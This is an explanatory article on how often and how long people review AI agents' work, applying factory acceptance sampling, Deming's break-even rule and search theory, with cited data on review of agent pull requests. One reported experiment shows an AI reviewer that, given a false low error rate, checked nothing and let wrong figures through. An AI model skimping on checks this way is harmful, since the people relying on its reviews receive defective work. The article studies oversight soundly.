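# How often to review an AI agent's work: acceptance sampling and inspection scheduling

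## What does factory inspection have to do with reviewing AI agents?

Acceptance sampling uses statistics to decide whether to accept a batch of goods after checking only some of them. Inspection scheduling determines how often to stop a running machine or process and check it. Factories, auditors and maintenance engineers have long used such methods because checking takes time, missed faults cost money, and they usually can't check everything. People who give work to AI agents now face the same trade-off. Here, an agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a code editor or a document store, to carry out multi-step tasks and deliver a result.

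Suppose an insurer has an agent that writes 200 claim summaries a day, and carefully checking one against the file takes six minutes. Checking all of them would take twenty hours. A reviewer with five hours can check fifty, and the other 150 go out unread, so somebody has to decide whether checking a quarter of the summaries is enough.

That decision concerns finished outputs, and the long-run share of outputs that someone reviews is the review rate. In a single long piece of work, someone must also decide where the agent should pause for review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the people in charge of the code then merge or turn down. How many of them to read in the morning is a question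 about the review rate, but even reading all three would not settle whether the agent should have paused at midnight to show someone its results so far.

Pausing matters because an agent builds on its own early mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the step where each first went wrong. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between a fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because an AI model did the tracing and many of the runs were only a few dozen steps long or shorter. A reviewer who looks only at the end may well find the fault, but by then the agent has spent most of the run building on it.

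### The terms, and the trouble with "defect"

A handful of terms cover both decisions. The examples are invented, apart from the two lots.

| Term | Meaning | In coding | In document work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | A fault in an output for which the owner of the task would send it back | A patch that fixes the reported bug and breaks login for some users | A contract summary with the wrong notice period |
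| Error rate (*p*) | The share of outputs that are defective before review | 6 of 100 patches, so 6% | 3 of 150 summaries, so 2% |
| Review cost (*k*) | The cost of checking one output or one checkpoint, in minutes or money | 20 minutes of an engineer's time | 6 minutes with the contract open alongside |
| Escape | A defect that passes review, or that nobody reviews, and reaches use | The login fault goes live | The client receives the wrong notice period |
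| Escape cost (*L*) | The downstream cost of one escape | Nine hours of tracing and repair | Another year's fee on a contract the client meant to end |
| Checkpoint | A point at which the agent's work waits for review before it goes on or goes out | The agent shows its plan before it edits any files | The agent submits its list of sources before it drafts |
| Lot | A batch of outputs that the reviewer accepts or rejects together on the evidence of a sample | A week's dependency-update pull requests from one workflow | A day's 500 support-ticket summaries |

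For long runs, the error rate is sometimes measured per step instead of per output. Both examples of a lot come from tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a blog post that applies the factory methods to agents. The post sensibly warns against mixing outputs from different workflows in one lot, because each workflow is a separate process with its own error rate.

Most of these terms carry over easily from manufacturing, but "defect" is harder to apply. A drawing specifies a bolt's diameter and tolerance, so two inspectors with the same gauge will nearly always agree on whether it passes. The standard for an agent's work depends partly on the owner's judgment. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written by AI, and distinguishes correctness from "reviewability". A correct change can still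 be hard to accept because it has no rationale, no tests, or nobody who will answer for it later. If the owner would send it back for that reason, it counts as a defect here. Two owners can therefore review the same hundred outputs and arrive at different error rates without either being wrong.

The reviewer also learns less from inspecting the item itself. Wang and colleagues point out that a conventional integrity check can confirm that nobody has corrupted a stored item, but a statement in an agent's memory may be intact and have been false from the start. The reviewer can judge whether it is right only from its source and its meaning. The contract summary with the wrong notice period looks exactly like a correct one, so the reviewer has to go back to the contract, which takes most of the six minutes.

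Defects in an agent's work can also take a long time to surface. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that run agents. It found that coding is a rare case in which compilers and test suites give quick feedback. For one team's insurance agent, feedback came through financial losses and late patient approvals. This month's error rate for such work will miss defects that nobody has discovered yet. So a team that wants to use any of the models from manufacturing must first write down what it would reject and how long it waits before it calls an output sound.

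### From telephone parts to bullets

The methods began with telephone equipment. Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of AT&T, wanted someone to interpret inspection data from its Hawthorne works, and the job went to Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Shewhart sketched the first modern control chart in a memorandum issued on 16 May 1924. Every process varies a little by chance, and Shewhart computed the chart's limits from that variation. When a sample from the production line fell outside the limits, the operators had grounds to stop the line and look for a specific cause.

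Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, also at Bell Laboratories, studied how to inspect goods that a producer had already made. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) uses probability theory to protect the buyer from bad lots at the least inspection expense. The inspector draws a random sample from each discrete lot the producer submits, counts the defective items, and accepts or rejects the whole lot on that count. By 1927 they had tables for a version in which the inspector checks every item in a rejected lot and removes the defective ones, according to *Chapter 1 Introduction Historical Background* of an online quality control textbook.

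American industry was slow to adopt these methods, and by 1937 only a dozen or so mass-production industries used them in normal operation. That changed with the Second World War. The need for sampling is clearer with munitions than with telephone parts, because testing a bullet uses it up. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from NIST, gives this example: an army that tests every bullet has none left to ship, but if it tests none, some may fail in battle. In 1942 Dodge and Romig completed a set of sampling tables for Army Ordnance, meant for a continuing stream of lots from one supplier. If the supplier's quality fell below an agreed level, inspection tightened automatically and the supplier bore the cost of the returned lots. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982), a Bell Laboratories account, describes how these wartime plans led to the military standard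 still in use forty years later.

NIST gives three conditions for using acceptance sampling: testing destroys the product, checking everything costs too much, or checking everything takes too long. The last two fit agent work well enough. The first does not apply to reading an agent's summary, which leaves the summary intact.

The insurer in the example has two separate jobs, judging each batch and watching the process that produces it. To decide whether yesterday's 200 summaries can go out, it needs a sampling plan, which sets how many of the 200 the reviewer must check and how many defects are too many. NIST stresses that such a plan is for deciding whether to accept the batch, not for estimating its quality. Checking whether the agent has got worse since the vendor changed the model takes a record of reviews over weeks, of the kind that Shewhart's chart organises. Neither method covers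 when to pause one long run. That decision is closer to a maintenance engineer's choice of how long to let a machine run before opening it up.

### How much agent work people review now

The most widely circulated figure is that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects get no recorded review. It comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which examined 33,596 such pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub, in repositories with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). Of these, 20,621 had no recorded review, and another 7,625 were reviewed only by other agents. A human visibly took part in about 16%.

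The data are much older than the paper. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, uses the same collection and dates the pull requests to between 24 December 2024 and 30 July 2025. Among merged pull requests, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of opening, which leaves little time to read them. Russo also notes that the last recorded closing came less than four hours after the last pull request opened. Some late-July pull requests therefore had very little time to be reviewed before the record ended, which raises the 61% by an unknown amount.

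There are other reasons not to rely on the 61% figure. Duma and colleagues warn that a maintainer who reads a change and merges it without comment leaves no trace. The pooled percentage also depends heavily on a few projects. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) drew a pool of 19,403 pull requests from the same dataset, and a single repository supplied 39.3% of it; two repositories supplied 57.5%. The results were quite different when Duma and colleagues compared agents and people within the same repositories. There, 29% of agent pull requests had no review, against 35% of human ones, and humans took part in about 30% of each. The 61% probably reflects which projects are in the collection more than how people treat agents.

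The newer *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers the full history of 2,860 repositories up to February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, while the share for human pull requests stayed at about 14%. Unlike the earlier 61% figure, these figures include only merged pull requests and count only human reviews, so the difference between 61% and 12% doesn't measure a trend. The 12% figure is still the better guide to recent practice.

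It is also less certain than it looks. Averaged over projects and over the whole period, 40.1% of agent pull requests had no human in the discussion except the person who launched the agent, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no human except their author. Agent work gets more independent review than human work if the person who launched the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and much less if that person counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

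The most detailed evidence on the second decision, where to pause, is the survey by Pan and colleagues, which ran from 28 July to 29 October 2025 and covers 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent ran at most ten before a human stepped in, and 47% said fewer than five. Only 31 answered the question about evaluation, and 74% of them said they relied on human checking. Two teams described something close to a sampling plan in interviews. They had an AI model score its confidence in each output, sent the doubtful ones to experts, and had people check a random share of the rest.

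Those step counts come from systems built on mid-2025 models, and practice has changed since, at least in coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users were still monitoring the agent, since they interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

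In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's default for individual and team subscriptions so that an automated classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the reason was that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. This is one vendor's data on its own product, but the difference is large. Users seem to have treated approving each action mostly as a formality, while actually reading the plans. Vorwerck reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

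### Three quantities

These figures don't show whether people review too much or too little. Leaving 12% of changes unread could be reckless for payment code but far too cautious for spelling fixes. In projects that merge some work unread, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. They interpret this as a sign that projects sort changes by perceived risk.

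To do that sorting numerically, a team needs the error rate *p*, the review cost *k* and the escape cost *L*. More review is worthwhile when *p* or *L* is higher, and less when *k* is higher. The simplest model combines the three into a break-even error rate, at which reviewing an output costs as much as it saves. The easiest to estimate is *k*, since a team can time a few dozen reviews. Estimating *p* requires past reviews with a recorded verdict, which a silent merge does not provide. *L* is the hardest to estimate because it averages over faults of very unequal size. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, and one bad action among those could cost more than hundreds of ordinary mistakes.

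## At what error rate does reviewing every output pay?

Reviewing an output costs *k* whether or not it is defective. Leaving it unreviewed costs *L* if it is defective and nothing otherwise. If a share *p* of outputs are defective, an unreviewed output therefore costs *pL* on average. Review pays when *pL* is greater than *k*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *k/L*. The cheapest policy is to review everything when the error rate is above this break-even point and nothing when it is below.

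This all-or-none rule comes from W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician best known for his work on quality with Japanese manufacturers. He devoted a chapter of *Out of the Crisis* (1986) to the rule.

Suppose a review takes 6 minutes and an escape costs 600, because someone has to trace the fault, repair it and deal with whoever relied on it. The break-even error rate is 6/600, or 1%. The average cost per output, in minutes, is then:

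| Error rate | Review every output | Review half | Review none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 1% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5% | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |

The insurer would spend 20 hours reviewing a day's 200 summaries. This would prevent 40 hours of trouble at an error rate of 2%, but only 10 hours at 0.5%.

A team doesn't need to know *p* very precisely to make this decision. In *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, Hald (1978) takes the loss from a wrong decision to be proportional to the distance between the true error rate and the break-even rate. If the true rate is 0.9% and the insurer reviews everything anyway, it wastes 36 seconds per summary. The loss is larger when the true rate is far from 1%, but a wrong decision is also easier to notice then.

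### Why reviewing half is never the cheapest

Let *s* be the share of outputs that someone reviews. The average cost per output is

*sk* + (1 − *s*)*pL* = *pL* − *s*(*pL* − *k*).

This is a straight line in *s*, so its lowest point is at one end. At an error rate of 2%, each review takes 6 minutes and saves an expected 12. The saving is the same for every summary, so reviewing all of them is best. At 0.5%, each review takes 3 minutes more than it is expected to save, so reviewing none is best. At exactly 1%, the expected total time is the same at every review rate.

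If *p* is known and the defects are independent of one another, no plan can beat both reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. Suppose a plan checks 50 summaries and reads the other 150 only if the first 50 look bad. Three defects among the first 50 would be bad luck, and the other 150 would still be defective at rate *p*. Puntel (1995), in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, describes how a factory that samples lots of the same quality accepts some and rejects others, though the accepted lots are no better than the rejected ones. For *N* outputs, the expected cost of any such plan is *NpL* minus (*pL* − *k*) times the average number of reviews, regardless of how the plan chooses which outputs to review.

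### Deming's two costs

Deming wrote the rule for a factory that buys parts. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) explains that his *k*₁ is the cost of inspecting one incoming part, and *k*₂ is the cost of taking apart, repairing, reassembling and retesting a finished product because a defective part went into it. These correspond to the review cost *k* and the escape cost *L*. The factory also has to replace each defective part, but it pays for that whether it finds the defect early or late, so the replacement cost doesn't affect the comparison.

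The time it takes to redo a defective output also cancels out, provided that somebody has to redo it eventually. If nobody ever corrects the escapes, catching a defect saves only *L* minus the correction time. With a 30-minute correction, the break-even rate in the running example rises only slightly, from 1% to 1.05%. But if *L* were only 60 minutes, the same correction would double the break-even rate from 10% to 20%.

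SPC for Excel repeats two of Deming's examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test an integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so its break-even rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, so the company wasted almost $18 per 60-circuit set by testing them all. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. The store's error rate was 0.1%, so it should have checked every transaction. The store's error rate was nearly seven times the circuits' defect rate, but the cases differed even more in the relative cost of a miss, which was 2,000 times the cost of a check in the store and 100 times in the factory.

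Unlike *L*, Deming's *k*₂ covers only the cost of repairs inside the factory, which an accountant can look up. He assumed that the factory tests every finished product and that this test catches every product with a bad part in it. Much agent work has no final test. If a claim summary is wrong and nobody checks it against the file, the customer may discover the mistake, and *L* has to include whatever happens after that.

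Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the logic of Deming's formula but objects that the cost of accepting a defective item is hard to work out. Most of that cost is damage to the company's reputation, which grows the further a defect travels before someone finds it. Deming himself wrote in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (Deming, 1975) that no dollar value can be placed on a customer's unhappiness and the loss of future business. He also suspected that if Japanese manufacturers had relied on cost-benefit analysis, they would have rejected statistical quality control in 1949 or would still have been studying it. His own rule is a cost-benefit analysis, and it works best where the final test catches defects before they reach the customer.

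### The rule in real factories

In 1985 Emmanuel Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems and inspection technology in manufacturing, published several examples of the rule in use. In these cases, practice agreed with the rule, and inspecting everything saved money where the rule called for it. Because he selected the cases, they are poor evidence of how often factories get the answer right, though they are good evidence that a factory can apply the rule.

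Deming saw full inspection as a temporary measure, which a factory stops once it has improved the process enough to bring the error rate below break-even. In several of Papadakis's examples, the error rate was still above break-even after a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. A team that uses an agent could easily end up in the same position. It can rewrite the instructions and add automatic tests, but it usually can't retrain the vendor's model. If the error rate settles at 2% in the running example, the team will keep reviewing every output.

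Puntel is more sceptical that the rule is usable. His master's thesis examined incoming inspection at Sanden, which makes compressors for car air conditioning, and he argues that a factory seldom has the numbers it needs. It must inspect to find *p*, then inspect again from time to time because *p* can change. The costs depend on data from several departments, and the same analyst can reach completely different results by counting slightly different things. Puntel suggests that someone without good data will be tempted to overestimate *k*₂, so that inspecting everything becomes the habit. He offers no measurements of this, but it is a believable account of how cautious managers estimate a number they don't have.

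We can check his point about *p* with the running example, where a hundred reviews take ten hours. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing a hundred outputs without a defect, and an agent with a rate of 2% has a 13% chance. A hundred outputs without a defect are therefore encouraging, but they are weak grounds for giving up review altogether.

### When a partial rate is cheapest

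The all-or-nothing answer depends on several assumptions:

- The error rate is known and stays the same.
- Defects are independent, so one defective output says nothing about the next.
- The reviewer finds every defect.
- Every escape costs the same.
- Every review costs the same, although in practice a reviewer can skim or read closely.

Without the third assumption, reviewers miss some defects, so each review saves less on average and the break-even error rate rises. Reviewing either every output or none is still cheapest, as long as the misses are also independent. Without some of the other assumptions, reviewing only some of the outputs can be cheapest.

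The independence of errors matters most. Suppose the insurer's agent makes no mistakes on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day a broken link to the claims database makes all 200 summaries wrong. The average error rate is 1%, exactly break-even, so reviewing everything and reviewing nothing both use an average of 1,200 minutes a day. But one summary is enough to identify the bad day. Reading one each morning takes 6 minutes, and reading the other 199 on the bad day adds an average of about 12 minutes a day, for a total of about 18 minutes a day instead of 1,200.

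Few faults are that uniform, but a changed prompt or a broken tool tends to spoil many outputs at once. Hald's analysis of factory lots leads to the same conclusion. If a process has a constant, acceptable error rate and never goes wrong, the producer should accept every lot without inspection. Sampling is worthwhile because sooner or later the process does go wrong. In Hald's experience, the error rate also usually varies from lot to lot even when nothing has gone wrong, and a sample then helps to separate the bad lots from the good ones.

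Reviewing only some outputs can also be the best choice when *p* is known, if reviews beyond a certain number take up more valuable time. The insurer's reviewer has time for 50 summaries a day, at 6 minutes each. Suppose that any further review would take a claims handler away from customers, a loss equivalent to 20 minutes per summary. At an error rate of 2%, each review prevents an expected 12 minutes of trouble. That justifies the first 50 reviews but not the other 150, so the insurer should review exactly a quarter of the summaries, because that is how many the reviewer has time for.

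The cost of escapes may not be proportional to their number either. If a client forgives one wrong summary a month but leaves after the second, preventing the last fraction of an expected escape is worth very little, and the cheapest plan is to review slightly fewer than all outputs.

### Different costs for different kinds of output

The 600-minute figure is usually an average across different kinds of output. Suppose 80% of the insurer's summaries concern routine claims, where an escape takes up 100 minutes, and 20% concern disputed claims, where it takes up 2,600. If both kinds have the same error rate, the average escape still takes up 600 minutes, but the break-even error rate is 6% for routine claims and about 0.23% for disputed ones.

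| Error rate, both kinds | One rule for all summaries | Cost per output | A separate rule for each kind | Cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Review everything | 6 minutes | Review disputed claims only | 2.8 minutes |
| 0.5% | Review nothing | 3 minutes | Review disputed claims only | 1.6 minutes |

Separating the two kinds roughly halves the cost in both rows. The insurer then reviews all of one kind and none of the other, which makes its overall review rate 20%. A team that reviews a fifth of its agent's work may therefore be following Deming's rule by applying it separately to each kind of work. The open-source projects seem to do this when they read most of an agent's bug fixes and leave most of its test changes unread.

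Error rates and review times may also differ between kinds of output. Reviewing a kind pays if its own *pL* is greater than its *k*. When there isn't time to review every kind that meets this test, the reviewer should start with those for which *pL* is largest relative to *k*, because each minute of review saves the most there.

Inspectors of imported plants face a similar problem with a fixed budget. *Optimal Inspection of Imports to Prevent Invasive Pest Introduction* estimates infestation rates from past records of live plant shipments to the United States, and finds that inspectors should concentrate on the largest lots with the highest infestation rates and leave some lots unsampled. It also finds that an agency that wants to keep a basic level of inspection on every lot should send any spare capacity to those same lots.

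### Rare, very costly escapes

Sorting by kind works only if a team can recognise beforehand which outputs would cause the most work if they were wrong, and often it can't. Suppose 999 escapes in every 1,000 cause 100 minutes of work each, and the remaining one causes 500,000 minutes, about four years of one person's work. The average is again 600 minutes, but five-sixths of it comes from one escape in a thousand.

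A team that estimates this average from its own records will probably get it badly wrong. If it has 200 escapes on record, there is an 82% chance that none of them is the very costly kind. The team will then put *L* at 100 minutes and the break-even rate at 6%, so it will release work unread at an error rate of 2%, twice the true break-even rate. If the records include one very costly escape, the team will put *L* at about 2,600 minutes and the break-even rate at 0.23%, and will review far too much. No team with 200 recorded escapes would arrive at the correct 1%. Reducing the standard error of the average to 20% would take more than 17,000 recorded escapes, far more than a team should let through to get an estimate.

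It is more practical to calculate how large *L* would have to be for review to save time overall. The threshold is *k/p*, and a team can usually measure both *k* and *p*. With a 6-minute review and an error rate of 0.5%, the threshold is 1,200 minutes. If ordinary escapes lose 100 minutes each and the worst imaginable one loses 500,000, the average reaches 1,200 when about one escape in 450 is of the worst sort. The owner of the work still has to judge whether that is plausible, but the question is about a specific disaster, which an insurer's lawyers or a company's engineers can discuss. The calculation also shows how much the case for review depends on that one possibility.

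Even a correct average can be misleading, because under the rule a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 500,000 minutes counts the same as a certain loss of 500. A large insurer can spread such losses over many years and clients, but a small firm that one such loss would bankrupt has good reason to keep reviewing even when its error rate is well below *k/L*.

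## How long should each review take?

The all-or-none rule assumes that every review takes six minutes and finds any defect. In practice, a reviewer can spend two minutes or twenty on a claim summary, and finds more defects with more time. The reviewer therefore chooses the review cost *k*, which is written *V* below.

The mathematics for choosing how long a review should take comes from hunting submarines. *Search Theory* (Richardson 1986) traces the field to Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in the US Navy's antisubmarine research group during the Second World War. Koopman worked out how to divide a limited amount of searching among the places where a target might be. The wartime report was confidential, but Koopman later published a reworked version in *The Theory of Search* (1957). *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo 2026) applies the theory to people checking AI drafts, and acknowledges that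 its main formulas are Koopman's for the case of a single place to search.

### A review as a search

Suppose a summary contains one defect, and the reviewer has the same small chance of finding it in every minute of looking. If finding it takes τ minutes on average, the detection probability *d*, which is the chance that a reviewer who checks a defective output finds the defect, is

*d* = 1 − exp(−*V*/τ).

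With τ = 5 minutes, a review finds 63% of defects in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. The insurer's six-minute review would find only 70%.

A defect that the reviewer finds costs *R* minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs *L*. The average cost per output is therefore

*V* + *p*[*dR* + (1 − *d*)*L*].

The reviewer should continue as long as the next minute saves more than a minute. After *V* minutes, the chance that the output has a defect and the reviewer hasn't found it is *p* exp(−*V*/τ). The next minute finds such a defect with a probability of about 1/τ, which saves *L* − *R*. Another minute is therefore worthwhile while

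*p* exp(−*V*/τ) × (*L* − *R*)/τ > 1.

At the start *V* is zero and the exponential equals 1, so even the first minute pays only if *p* is greater than τ/(*L* − *R*). This threshold, *p*₀, takes the place of *k/L*. Above it, the best review time is the one at which the two sides are equal:

*V* = τ ln(*p*/*p*₀).

In Lijo's worked case, τ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *L* is 600, so the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

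| Error rate | Best review time (minutes) | Defects found | Escape rate | Total cost per output (minutes) | Cost without review (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% | 5.9 | 6 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% | 9.5 | 12 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85% | 14.4 | 30 |
| 20% | 15.8 | 96% | 0.85% | 22.8 | 120 |

The escape rate is the same in every row above the threshold because the reviewer always stops when the chance of a remaining defect has fallen to *p*₀, however high it started. So a more accurate agent saves the reviewer time without reducing defects in the released work, until its error rate drops below the threshold and review is no longer worthwhile.

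The time saved depends on the ratio of the old error rate to the new one. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% shortens the best review by 11.5 minutes. A further cut to 0.1% would save another 11.5 minutes, but only if escapes were harmful enough to put the threshold below 0.1%.

A team that wants fewer escapes has to change one of the other quantities, and τ is usually the easiest. Suppose the insurer's agent starts citing the claim-file page behind each statement, and this halves τ to 2.5 minutes. The threshold also halves, so only 0.42% of summaries go out with a defect. At an error rate of 5%, the best review time falls from 8.9 minutes to 6.2. At 1%, it rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because a search that was barely worth starting is now more productive.

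### Why over-trust costs more than under-trust

The reviewer has to choose *V* using a guess at *p*. Suppose the true error rate is 5% but the reviewer believes it is 0.5%. That is below the threshold, so the reviewer releases everything unread. This saves 8.9 minutes of review per summary, but the total time, including dealing with the escapes, rises by 15.6 minutes. If the reviewer instead believes the rate is 50%, which is wrong by the same factor, they spend 20.4 minutes reviewing each summary, and the total time rises by only 7 minutes.

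Lijo gives a general formula. A reviewer who believes the error rate is *p*/*m*, and still checks something, spends τ ln *m* fewer minutes and lets through *m* times as many defects. The extra escapes cost (*m* − 1)*p*₀(*L* − *R*), which equals τ(*m* − 1) by the definition of *p*₀. The net loss is therefore

τ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*).

For *m* = 10 and τ = 5, over-trust saves the reviewer 11.5 minutes but causes 45 minutes of trouble, a net loss of 33.5 minutes. (The true error rate has to be above 8.5% here, or the reviewer would not check at all.) Under-trust by a factor of ten adds 11.5 minutes of review, which can at most prevent the 5 minutes of trouble caused by escapes from an ideal review. Small misjudgements matter little. Over-trust by a factor of two loses about 1.5 minutes, and under-trust by the same factor loses about 1 minute.

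Over-trust is also hard to notice, because the reviewer's timesheet shows only the minutes saved. Lijo compares this with an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting were right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. By Lijo's calculation, using the AI was worthwhile only if someone could undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. The consultants may have trusted the model too much or had little to lose from a wrong answer, and the published data fit both explanations.

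### Where the formulas fail

The formulas assume that the chance of finding a remaining defect is the same in every minute. De Guenin (1961) considered this fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks elsewhere. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, he solved the problem of how to distribute search effort for detection curves of any shape.

Reading a document is probably one of the cases where it fails, since some defects are much easier to spot than others. The reviewer finds the easy ones first, so each later minute is less likely to turn up a remaining defect. Suppose half the defects take 2 minutes to find on average and the other half take 8. With the other numbers unchanged, a review of the best length leaves a defect in about 0.8% of outputs when the agent's error rate is 2%, and in about 1.3% when it is 20%. A more accurate agent therefore does lead to somewhat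 cleaner work in this case. Part of Lijo's result on over-trust still holds for any detection curve. A reviewer who over-trusts the agent never takes longer, and never lets fewer defects through, than one with the right level of trust.

The formulas also assume that the reviewer reads for the full *V* minutes, even after finding a defect. Many reviewers would instead send the output back as soon as they found one. They would then spend the later minutes only on outputs where they had found nothing so far, which are more likely to be sound. In that case, the best escape rate falls slightly as the agent gets worse, from 0.84% at an error rate of 2% to 0.60% at 30%.

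A bigger exception is work that the reviewer can finish checking. If a brief contains nine figures, comparing all nine with the source catches any that are wrong. If the figures are also equally likely to be wrong, the chance of finding the defect rises in proportion to the number checked. The total cost then also changes linearly, so it is lowest when the reviewer checks either everything or nothing, as in Deming's rule.

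### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on work of this kind, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. Each draft was a brief giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for the quarter ending 30 June 2026. Lijo took the true figures from company filings made after the models' training data were collected. He then put one wrong figure in a set share of the drafts, for example by transposing digits or using another company's number. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's statement at a time, so checking the whole brief took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escape as a loss of 600 minutes, so a full check took 27 minutes and was worthwhile at error rates above 4.5%. The experiment took 540 sessions.

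In one part, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 defective drafts at each setting. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The returns diminish because the reviewer used its first lookup on a suspicious line, and found the wrong figure about twice as often as a random choice would have. An exponential curve with a τ of 3.1 lookups fits these results slightly better than a straight line, but not closely. It predicts 62% at three lookups, compared with the observed 48%.

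In another part of the study, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and let it decide how much to check. Over 120 reviews, the average number of lookups rose with the logarithm of the error rate, as expected from the search model. Individual reviews didn't follow that pattern, since 96% of them checked either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2%, three-quarters checked nothing. At 5%, where the two options came to nearly the same number of minutes, 54% checked every line, and from 10% upwards all of them did. The reviewer had in effect applied Deming's rule to the figures in its instructions. This was close to the best policy, though Lijo calculates that at 5% a single lookup would have come to about four fewer minutes per draft than either extreme.

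To test over-trust, Lijo used 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%. When told the true rate, the reviewer checked every draft and no wrong figure got through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the drafts went out with a wrong figure. Using the stated times for checks and missed errors, understating the rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of trouble.

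A warning didn't solve the problem. Lijo repeated the test with an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out wrong. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the wrong briefs all came from not looking. This suggests that a team should leave a doubtful error rate out of the instructions or set a minimum amount of checking.

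The experiment is good evidence that a false error rate can badly mislead an AI reviewer, because the effect was large and the drafts were the same in both conditions. It is much weaker evidence for the search model, partly because a full check of nine lines let no defects escape, which left the constant escape rate untested. The experiment also used only one reviewer model, which was shown the prices, information people rarely have. The defects were artificial, and Lijo couldn't compare them with natural ones because the drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no mistakes in 140 briefs. Lijo, an independent author working alone, fixed the hypotheses in advance, but recorded them in his own repository rather than an outside registry. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, and it does not measure how people review.

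The 140 sound briefs also show how unnecessary review adds expense and time. In a separate comparison, having Sonnet check Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. Neither method let an error through.

### Agents that check their own work

An agent can also do some of the checking before it hands over a result, so the reviewer starts with a lower *p*. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, studied this habit with the methods epidemiologists use to study smoking. They gave 106 agents, built on nine models, the same 20 data-analysis tasks without telling them to check anything, and recorded what each agent did. An agent counted as checking if it looked at the data before settling on a rule for the analysis, for instance by finding out whether the body mass index values were in valid units.

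The agents checked on 76% of the 2,120 tasks and gave a wrong or missing answer on 30%. After adjustment for the model and the task, each additional standard deviation in how often an agent had checked on earlier tasks was associated with 18% lower odds of a wrong or missing answer on the next one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 33% lower, so the true association could be very small.

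It is also only an association. Jiang and Colditz didn't assign the checking habit, and an agent that checks often may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. Another reason for caution is that wrong and missing answers fell slightly over time, from 31% to 29%, even though checking fell from 83% of the first ten tasks to 68% of the last ten.

Jiang and Colditz estimate that, if the association is causal, wrong and missing answers would have been about 7% less common had every agent checked as often as the top quarter did. In the search model with τ = 5, a 7% reduction in the error rate shortens the optimal review by about 22 seconds. That saving is worthwhile if the agent's extra checks take little time and compute, but the work still needs a reviewer.

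### How review time limits the gain from using agents

Review time also limits how much an agent can speed up the work. If someone reviews every output, the total time per task can't fall below the time it takes to review it, however fast and accurate the agent is.

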